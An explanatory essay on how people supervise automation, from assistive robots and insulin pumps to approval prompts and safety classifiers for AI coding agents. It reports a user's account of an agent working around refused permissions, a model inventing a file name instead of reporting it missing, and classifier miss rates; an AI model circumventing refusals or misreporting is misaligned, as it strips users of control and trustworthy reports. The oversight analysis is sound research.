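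Part of the explanation may be that the questionnaire asked how the device affected people's sense of competence, adaptability and self-esteem. Over the three weeks, manual users got faster and needed fewer commands, whereas automatic users mainly became more consistent. Learning to steer a difficult machine could make someone feel more competent in a way that clicking on a picture does not, even if both get the cup onto the table. In a discussion group before the trial, four participants named simplicity, affordability and reliability as their main concerns.

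Later papers sometimes overstate Kim and colleagues' result. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) cites it as showing significantly higher satisfaction with manual control, but in their own summary Kim and colleagues say only that automation failed to raise satisfaction in proportion to the effort it saved. The trial had ten people in two groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. No participant tried both modes, so the trial did not measure preference.

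Other studies found larger gains from automation. In *Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control*, partial automation was significantly faster than manual control for turning a knob, picking up a ball and grasping a bottle, which all take fine movement. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that a more autonomous robot improved people's performance but lowered their sense of agency, the feeling of causing the movement. The paper also cites earlier work in which some participants preferred steering the robot directly, although they performed worse that way.

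A designer who measures only speed, success and workload can build a system that improves all three but that some users like less. Sessions of an hour or two can't show whether those users would abandon it.

### Feeling in control without giving commands

The conflict is worse with feeding robots, because eating involves dozens of small decisions and often a conversation. Requiring a signal before every bite interrupts the meal, but a robot on a timer may deliver food while the person is talking.

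People with mobility impairments don't all want more automation in assistive systems. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier feeding study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which found that their preferences depended on comfort, predictability and the setting. A review by Fischer-Janzen and colleagues found that people tend to reject a highly autonomous robot if it makes more errors.

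Gupta and colleagues examined implicit control as a way to avoid choosing between commands and timers. They use the term for a robot that acts by itself but adjusts to signals that people give without trying. They analysed comments from users of two feeding robots. One uses glasses that sense head movement and the vibrations of chewing and speech. It brings the next bite forward when the wearer seems ready, and pauses when the wearer is chewing or talking. The other watches the person's face and changes how fast the spoon approaches and how close it comes.

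Seventeen people, two of them with motor impairments, compared the glasses with a system that waited for them to open their mouths and one that delivered bites at fixed intervals. Of the 15 relevant comments, 11 described feeling in control when the robot responded to what the person was doing. One participant with an impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal". The fixed timer also saved effort, but users rated it lower for preserving their sense of control, so that sense did not come simply from having less to do.

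Twenty-six people, none with an impairment, used the face-reading robot. The researchers didn't tell them that one of its two modes adapted to them, yet 13 of 15 relevant comments described the adaptive mode as responding to the user. People often liked opposite adjustments, with one pleased that the robot was faster and another that it was slower.

These counts need some caution. A single researcher sorted each set of comments, and some of the paper's researchers had helped to build the robots. Users of the face-reading robot were asked which mode they would keep and why, not directly about control. Only two of the 43 people had the kind of impairment that feeding robots are meant for. Someone who can pick up a fork has less at stake when a robot misreads a cue, and may be less patient with it.

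People's sense of control also depended on the robot interpreting their behaviour correctly. One person said it sometimes failed to notice they were still chewing, so they had to keep watching it. Others felt they had to sit unnaturally still. A few preferred opening their mouth to call for a bite, because it gave them a definite way to tell the robot what to do. With implicit signals, a person who wants to delay the robot has to think of some behaviour that will delay it.

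### A prosthetic hand that adjusts its own grip

Finger placement is an obvious thing to automate in a prosthetic hand, since people rarely think about where to put each finger. Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, combined users' control of individual fingers with automated grasping. They tested the combination on three amputees and seven people with intact arms, according to EPFL's *A smart artificial hand for amputees merges user and robotic control*.

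In December 2025, Trout and colleagues at the University of Utah published a study in which they fitted a commercial motorised hand with fingertips that sense pressure and the distance to a nearby object. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, uses the distance readings to position each finger for the object in front of it. The university's *U engineers give a bionic hand a mind of its own* explains that the user and the software share control, so someone who wants to open the hand and drop the object can still do so. Trout said the aim was to avoid "the user fighting the machine for control".

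The software starts helping when it detects a slight twitch in a muscle that flexes the hand. Users of the Utah hand decide to grasp, and the software controls the fingers. People's own movements work in a similar way. Michigan Public's *Amputees often feel disconnected from their bionic hands* (2025) quotes John Downey, a University of Chicago researcher who was not involved in the work, on the reflexes in the brain stem and spinal cord that handle the details.

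Four people with amputations between the elbow and the wrist tested it. One of them, Samoana Matagi, wore it on one arm and a body-powered hook on the other. The main everyday test was to pick up a cup and pretend to drink. Trout said the participants could do this very reliably with the software's help, and without it they crushed or dropped the cup every time. *Scientists built an AI co-pilot for prosthetic bionic hands* reports a somewhat smaller difference, with one or two successes in ten attempts without the software and 80% to 90% with it. Either way, the difference is far larger than the gains from pattern recognition in the nerve-transfer trial. Users also reported less mental effort and no increase in physical effort, according to Nature Asia (2025).

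The size of the gain depends on the comparison, in which users with little practice had to control their grip on an easily crushed cup with muscle signals alone. An experienced user with a familiar hand might do much better without help, as many people in Chadwell and colleagues' study did with their own prostheses.

The team ran all the tests in the laboratory, with settings and objects it had chosen, and Trout named home use as the next step. At home, a loose socket could produce the same slight twitch that starts the software, so the hand might begin to grasp when the user did not intend it. The distance sensors could limit the damage, since the hand would have nothing to grip unless an object was near. Utah started a home trial in September 2026, but of a different device. *From Lab to Living Room* (Lerner, 2026) describes it as a test of the LUKE arm, the commercial successor to the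 DEKA Arm, connected directly to the user's nerves.

Trout also said that nearly half of all users give up their prosthesis, often because of poor controls and the mental burden. This rate is about twice the average in the large review of older studies. The software doesn't address comfort or weight.

Jacob George, who runs the Utah laboratory, said that a robotic hand can outperform its user, but "when you actually give that to someone, they don't like it". He thinks such a hand feels foreign and out of the person's control. Four people succeeded with a cup, but they would have to live with the hand for months to find out whether sharing control solves this problem.

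### Being able to adjust the machine

Forecasting experiments suggest that giving people a little control can make them much more likely to accept a machine's output. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's, with a bonus for accuracy. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person.

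In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts. Tight limits on the changes barely reduced their willingness, so they seemed to care more about having some influence over the result than about how much they had. People who could make changes also forecast more accurately as a group, because more of them relied on the algorithm.

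However, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they were choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did. Avoidance therefore seems more likely when people have watched the algorithm fail or trust their own skill. Both conditions apply to a robot arm, because its user sees every mistake and has some ability to steer it.

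*Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) tested adjustable help by letting 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, decide for themselves how much a robot arm contributed when they shared control with it. All 17 settled on an arrangement, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they would have disliked a good fixed setting.

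Goldau and colleagues asked wheelchair users how much automation they wanted. At a trade fair in Düsseldorf, 24 people with limited use of their arms steered a robot arm to fetch objects from a shelf. The software suggested useful directions of movement as arrows on smart glasses, and the person chose whether to follow them. Everyone completed the task. Afterwards, on a scale from manual control to full automation, people most often chose the midpoint as their ideal, and nobody chose the highest levels. They explained that they wanted to be independent of technical devices, but agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential.

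People also tend to choose the midpoint when they are unsure, and these participants had just used a system that sat roughly there, with no manual or fully automatic version to compare it with. Their complaints are more specific. Many couldn't tell what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, and they wanted the system to show which object it was aiming for. Some also asked for manual control, for when the suggestions didn't include the right direction.

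People in these studies fairly readily let the machine handle the details of a movement, such as the position of each finger, the path of the arm or the exact moment of the next bite, as long as it got them right. They held on more firmly to choosing what to reach for and being able to stop or redirect the machine. The evidence that people will give up the details is stronger, since it includes measured improvements in effort and success. The evidence for what they want to keep rests mostly on what small groups said after short sessions. Preferences also vary from person to person. A few diners wanted to call for each bite, and someone who can't lift a cup alone has good reason to accept more help than someone who can.

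The table of wrong inferences shows what the design needs if users are to keep that control. If the machine's share is fixed at 0.8, a user can steer but has no effective way to correct a wrong aim. Either the share has to fall when the user pushes against the machine, or the user needs a separate stop command that bypasses the blend. Designers face a similar choice in approval settings for AI agents, which determine what an agent may do before a person can object.

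## Alarms and approval requests

When a machine does part of a task, its user has to watch it, answer its alarms and take over when it stops. People in the robot-arm trials did this for an hour or two at a time, but people with automatic insulin pumps do it day and night. In some studies, about a third of those who tried the first commercial system stopped using its automatic mode within a year. Programmers who supervise AI agents face similar repeated interruptions from approval requests, and many have found ways to switch the requests off.

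### What an automatic insulin pump leaves to its user

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many wear a pump that delivers it under the skin, at a slow background rate all day and in larger doses at meals. A hybrid closed-loop system adds a glucose sensor and software that adjusts the background rate based on the sensor's readings. It is "hybrid" because the user must still program the meal doses, as *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains. The first one on the market was the MiniMed 670G, which Medtronic released in 2016.

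In automatic mode, the 670G changes the background rate every five minutes. Its software is a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard engineering design with the general form

$$u(t)=K_P\,e(t)+K_I\int e(t)\,dt+K_D\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the gap between the measured glucose and the target, $u$ is the insulin rate, and the constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set how much each term counts. The rate rises when glucose is far above the target, has been above it for a long time, or is climbing quickly. The 670G also accounts for insulin it has already delivered, which keeps working for hours. The pump stops delivery up to 30 minutes before glucose is predicted to reach a preset low and restarts it once glucose recovers.

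Users have to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, they also have to calibrate the sensor with a finger prick every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompts them. In a trial for children, *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, researchers told families to do four to six finger pricks a day as well as the prompted calibrations.

The pump also returns to manual mode when its readings or insulin delivery stay outside set limits for too long. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a study of the two insulins in the 670G, reports why this happened. The table combines the exits for both insulins.

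| Why automatic mode ended | Exits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose above 300 mg/dL for an hour, or above 250 for three hours | 359 | 30% |
| Insulin delivery at its upper limit for too long | 194 | 16% |
| Insulin delivery at its lower limit for too long | 144 | 12% |
| User turned off automatic mode or suspended the pump | 180 | 15% |
| Cause not identified | 317 | 27% |

For comparison, the usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. The most common identified cause of these handovers was high glucose, so users often got control back just when the software had failed to bring their glucose down. The rule is sensible because glucose that stays high despite extra insulin can mean that the tube is blocked. But people whose diabetes is hard to control will get more handovers than people who need less help.

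### How many people stopped using automatic mode

*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* cites a study in which 33% of people using the 670G insulin pump had stopped using its automatic mode by the end of a year. Among children and young adults, 30% had stopped within six months, according to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020). The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports a third study, in which nearly a fifth of first-time users gave up the pump, mostly because they struggled to meet its technical demands.

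*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reports lower abandonment rates at an Australian clinic. Of the 71 children who started on hybrid closed-loop pumps there, six stopped using automatic mode within six months and four more stopped later.

Many people who kept automatic mode used it less over time. The young people in Healio's report spent 65.5% of their time in it in the first month and 51.2% at six months. They also wore the glucose sensor less, which explains part of the fall, since automatic mode can't run without it. In the Australian group, time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months, even though the children wore their sensors about as much as before. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* cites a demographically diverse group of adults in which 31% had never started automatic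 mode.

The review *Closed-loop systems* lists sensor error alerts, the work of calibrations and finger pricks, and too many alarms as the main reasons users gave up the 670G. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* adds trouble with supplies and insurance payments, problems with wearing the device, fear, and disappointment with the results. It also notes that people with poorer glucose control at the start used the automatic mode less, although they had more to gain from it. This may be because keeping the system running takes them more work, which would fit the 670G's rules for handing back control.

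Glucose sensors can cause unwanted alarms even when the pump has no automatic mode. In *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, 25 children stopped using their sensors over two years, seven of them because of too many alarms, the most common specific reason.

### Whether fewer alarms explain better persistence

People use the automatic modes of newer pumps much more. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports Medtronic's trial of the 670G's successor, now sold as the 780G. Over about three months, the 157 participants spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode and left it only 1.2 times a week on average. Outside trials, *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that the median time in automatic mode is more than 80% for several newer systems.

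Fewer people seem to give them up, too. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, four of 80 children and adolescents went back to injections within six months. For Loop, an open-source system, 3% of users reported stopping within six months, but another 11% stopped sending data without saying why (*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*). The true rate is so between 3% and 14%, below the 30% for young 670G users.

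The best evidence that the newer pumps interrupt people less is the FLAIR study, which compared the 670G directly with its successor in adolescents and young adults. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the successor gave fewer alerts but also kept glucose in the target range for more of the time. In the daily value formula, the newer pump takes less attention and saves more per use, and either change could persuade someone to keep it.

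The pumps also differ in that the 670G has a single fixed glucose target, while the 780G offers three and gives correction doses automatically, according to *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People*. Users of the newer pump can therefore choose their target and have to step in less often when glucose runs high.

The groups are also hard to compare. Trial volunteers get close support and know that researchers are watching, while the high 670G figures come from ordinary clinics. Loop users chose an open-source system, so they are probably more determined than patients who received a pump from their clinic. The median of 80% covers only people who are still sending data, so it leaves out anyone who has quit.

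Users of the 670G named alarms and handovers as reasons for stopping, and the newer pump reduced both, so this reduction probably explains part of the improvement. How much it explains is unknown, and to measure it researchers would have to give people the same pump with different alarm settings.

### Medication alerts in hospitals

Doctors who get too many alerts usually dismiss them one at a time. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact, the prescribing software warns them, and they can change the order or override the alert. Override rates range from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%, according to the review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*.

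Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts from a Saudi hospital. Doctors had overridden 92.2% of them. The two most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If those reasons were true, and not just the quickest options to pick from a menu, these doctors accepted the advice but still prescribed the drug.

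Doctors pay much more attention to some alerts. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* examined 46,212 medication alerts, also in Saudi Arabia, and found that doctors overrode only 22% to 29%, depending on the type of visit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined an alert about common painkillers that applied only to patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors overrode 37% of these alerts over five years, with yearly rates between 34% and 40%. The overrides also followed a sensible pattern, with doctors overriding 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before but only 4% for patients who had not.

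At one large academic medical centre, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports this case, but not whether harm to patients fell afterwards.

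### Why most alerts about rare events are false

A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 4.5 harmful actions on average and about 50 harmless ones, so the supervisor gets about 54 alerts, and only 8% are real. In general, if a fraction $h$ of actions is harmful and the monitor catches a fraction $s$ of these and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

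$$\frac{sh}{sh+f(1-h)}$$

| Harmful actions per 1,000 | Share caught | Share wrongly flagged | Alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 5% | 54 | 8% |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 55 | 9% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.5% | 9 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.5% | 5 | 8% |

Catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes what the supervisor sees, because nearly all the alerts come from the 995 harmless actions. Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes almost half of the alerts real. But if harmful actions then become ten times rarer, for instance because the agent improves, the share of real alerts falls back to 8%. So as an agent becomes safer, its monitor has to raise false alarms less often to keep the supervisor's attention.

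A supervisor who dismisses every alert in the first row is right 92% of the time and learns from experience that dismissing alerts is safe. This effect is stronger when the system asks for approval of every action, because only one request in 200 then involves a harmful action.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, the default setting still asked for approval before every file change and command. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

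A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 5 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a perfect supervisor approves 99.5%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they read at least some of what it shows them.

Anthropic arranged a study of whether people notice dangerous approval requests, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

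Anthropic then gave the same 1,053 commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

The testers probably did worse than programmers would on their own projects, because nothing they cared about was at risk. Anthropic also makes the product and benefits when people let it run longer. But a company whose product asks users for approval has little reason to exaggerate how badly they review requests, and independent surveys also find that many programmers approve them without much thought.

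*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who work in software and use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approval defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

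In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents approved without close review more often than those who did not, 70% against 43%. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, although heavy users may still hear of more problems and face more requests in ways the adjustment missed. Either way, warning people about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make them read the requests.

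Approval requests can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files, found that 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that gave the user too little information. The requests typically show the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

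### Requests in plain language

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval requests that described each action in ordinary words. The 113 participants, all Americans from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

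One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had not cleared, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
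| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant was already at work. When it asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Yan's experiment doesn't show why, but they may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk.

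Fewer requests did not make people more careful in Yan's study, which is evidence against fatigue as the only cause. But a session with about two minutes of decisions is too short to tire anyone, and Anthropic's testers got worse mainly as requests accumulated. Yan's participants also refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because "read private messages" is easier to judge than a line of code.

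Yan added more people to the experiment's rules group after the random assignment had ended, so the groups are not strictly comparable. The experiment also counted a call to the airport to confirm the flight as overreach, but most people in every group approved the call, so users may welcome some actions outside the assigned task.

The first group took about eight seconds per request. At that pace, approving 1,000 requests would take over two hours. The 54 alerts in the worked example would take about seven minutes, and the nine alerts just over a minute.

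### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The share of turns that users interrupt also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until the agent stops.

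Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't measure how closely people watch. Users who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can redirect the agent at the next request. Turns without approval stops may also run longer, giving users more time to interrupt. And users who disliked supervising the agent had probably left before their 750th session.

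Users interrupt agents for many reasons that have little to do with danger. Anthropic found that the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting an agent that has gone off course saves the user time, but an interruption may come too late to stop a command that deletes files in a second.

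Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops outnumber human interruptions. Claude Code asks the user to choose between approaches or to clarify a vague request, so its questions are more like the plans that users reject 39% of the time than the commands they approve with little scrutiny.

Supervising an agent can be demanding even when the agent reduces a developer's workload. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all the developers reported both, and checking made up more of their remaining work.

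### What replaced step-by-step approval

Many users had at least partly abandoned approval requests as an oversight tool before Anthropic offered an alternative. By June 2026, 62% had used a setting that skips all permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all checks off. About half of active users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, and such programs can do almost anything.

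A safer option is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can do little damage. But Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain, because users have to configure each new ability, and that tasks that need the internet break the isolation. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that some developers approve requests more freely inside a sandbox and rely on its limits for protection instead of on the requests.

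Anthropic's own replacement, auto mode, lets most actions through and checks the rest. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo. Everything else goes to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick check flags doubtful actions, and a slower one re-examines them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, much as the 670G returns to manual mode.

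In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option called Auto-review, in which a separate reviewer agent gives final approval (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*).

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the classifier's error rates. Anthropic measured how often it wrongly flagged actions using 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, and how often it missed harm using 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The last two columns below apply these rates to the earlier example, in which 5 of 1,000 actions are harmful.

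| | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | Alerts per 1,000 actions | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 89 | 5% |
| Both checks | 17% | 0.4% | 8 | 51% |

The slower check removes most false alarms but lets more harm through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. A robot arm that reaches for the wrong cup also misjudges what its user wants.

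The trade can still be worthwhile if a person has to judge the alerts. The quick check alone catches 93.4% of the harm and produces 89 alerts, while both checks together catch 83% and produce eight. If reviewers' success at spotting real danger is more than about a ninth lower with 89 alerts than with eight, using both checks protects better. Among Anthropic's testers, that success fell by about 70% after 50 requests.

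Data from real use also supports auto mode, though less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and the grading was done by an AI model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

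Blocking an action does not always stop an agent from continuing the task another way. One user interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and took a different approach. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the user said. Looking for an alternative can be useful, but the user couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with their reason for refusing.

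Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would sharply cut the number of requests. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 1,000 actions would produce eight requests, about the same as the number of classifier alerts in the table. An AI model judged which actions were irreversible, and the estimate may not hold for Claude Code. Software would also have to recognise an irreversible action before it happens, which is difficult when a short command starts a long script.

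## Knowing when an AI is wrong: mental models, explanations and inspection tools

Even if an agent asks for approval only before irreversible actions, someone still has to identify the harmful requests, and an average error rate doesn't help much with that. A programmer who knows only that an agent is right 95% of the time has no reason to doubt one request more than another. If she also knows that its errors usually happen when it tidies up old files, she can read those requests closely and approve the others quickly. Prosthesis wearers can likewise plan around failures that follow a pattern.

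### Errors that follow a rule

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced the idea that people work better with an AI system whose errors follow a simple, consistent rule. "Error boundary" is their term for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. A supervisor's mental model is a belief about where that line runs.

The researchers tested the idea with a game on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Players watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. A player could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button to work out the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button paid nothing. The researchers decided at random which kinds of object were defective, so players could not use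 any expertise and could learn only which kinds of cases Marvin got wrong.

If Marvin is right with probability $p$, accepting its verdict is worth, in cents,

$$4p-16(1-p)=20p-16$$

Accepting a verdict has a positive expected payoff only when $p$, the probability that it is right, is above 0.8. Suppose the AI, Marvin, is right about 80 of 100 objects, and the 20 it gets wrong are all small circles. A player who knows only Marvin's accuracy and accepts every verdict earns $3.20 and loses $3.20. A player who knows about the small circles accepts only the other 80 verdicts and earns $3.20, although Marvin's accuracy is the same.

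Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game. Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also tended to fall as the number of visible features increased, because players had more possible rules to consider.

The researchers then made the errors less regular. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects covered by the rule, and never on others, players still learned to make the best choice. When it failed on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half. The payoffs may explain part of this, because accepting a verdict on objects the rule didn't cover was now worth an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so even a player who had found the rule had little to gain from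 following it.

One player's record shows how people learn such a rule. Marvin made its errors on small circles. The player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, then made another mistake on a red one before realising that colour did not matter. After about 45 rounds, the player made few mistakes. Each mistake cost the player 16 cents, but a programmer learning about an agent this way might lose files.

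The experiment probably makes learning look easier than it is. To exclude people who weren't trying, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players, which would also have removed players who tried but never found the rule.

### When an update moves the errors

A mental model can become wrong when the system changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that because people learn where an AI is reliable over many interactions, a new version should remain consistent with what they have learned. Bansal and colleagues summarise experiments in which an update made the AI more accurate but hurt the team's performance, because the new version made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one.

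They measure how well an update preserves what users know as

$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Under the payoffs from the assembly-line game, a more accurate system can produce a worse result. The numbers below are illustrative. The old version fails on 20 small circles in every 100 objects, and the player has learned to check small circles and accept everything else. Both updates raise accuracy from 80% to 90%.

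| Version | Where it fails | $C$ | Earnings with old habits | Earnings after learning the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 small circles | | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| Update A | 10 red squares, which the old version got right | 87.5% | $1.20 | $3.60 |
| Update B | 10 of the small circles, all blue | 100% | $3.20 | $3.60 |

With update A, the player still checks the small circles, so the 20 repaired errors add nothing to the earnings. Each new error costs 20 cents, because the player loses a 4-cent gain and pays a 16-cent penalty. Ten new errors remove more than half of the earnings. Update B costs the player nothing, even if nobody announces it.

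Bansal and colleagues recommend training new versions with a penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, even if this makes them somewhat less accurate than they could be. That makes sense when users are slow to relearn where the system fails, or when mistakes are serious. A user who would learn the new pattern of errors within a day might be better off with the more accurate version and a clear notice of what has changed.

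### Language models fail in less obvious places

The assembly line had a few shapes, sizes and colours. A language model, the kind of AI that produces text and runs most agents, takes any text as input, so a feature nobody would think to check can trigger an error.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for such triggers. It collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, and an AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt, collects new responses, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation includes 5 to 15 of these experiments.

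In one case, Google's Gemma model was asked to explain a short program with a function that returns a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Called with 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. A user who concluded from the wrong answers that Gemma can't do this arithmetic would have the wrong mental model, because the misleading names caused the error.

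Another model invented a file name instead of reporting that the file was missing, because of an instruction to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it reported the problem. A supervisor could easily write such an instruction to keep an agent's messages short.

Supervisors who can't find the real rule may settle for one that is too simple. According to *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), this creates blind spots and can leave people doing worse than they would unaided. According to the same paper, many AI systems also give different outputs for slightly different inputs, which makes their errors look more like the two-sided randomness that defeated the assembly-line players.

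Teaching people how a system works does not necessarily help them catch its errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with a writing assistant after giving them different descriptions of it. Some descriptions covered what the assistant does, and others covered how it works. The researchers planted ungrammatical suggestions in its output. People who had read how it works understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The result is tentative because the sample was small, but one possible explanation is that reading how the assistant works made people more confident in it without helping them recognize when to doubt it.

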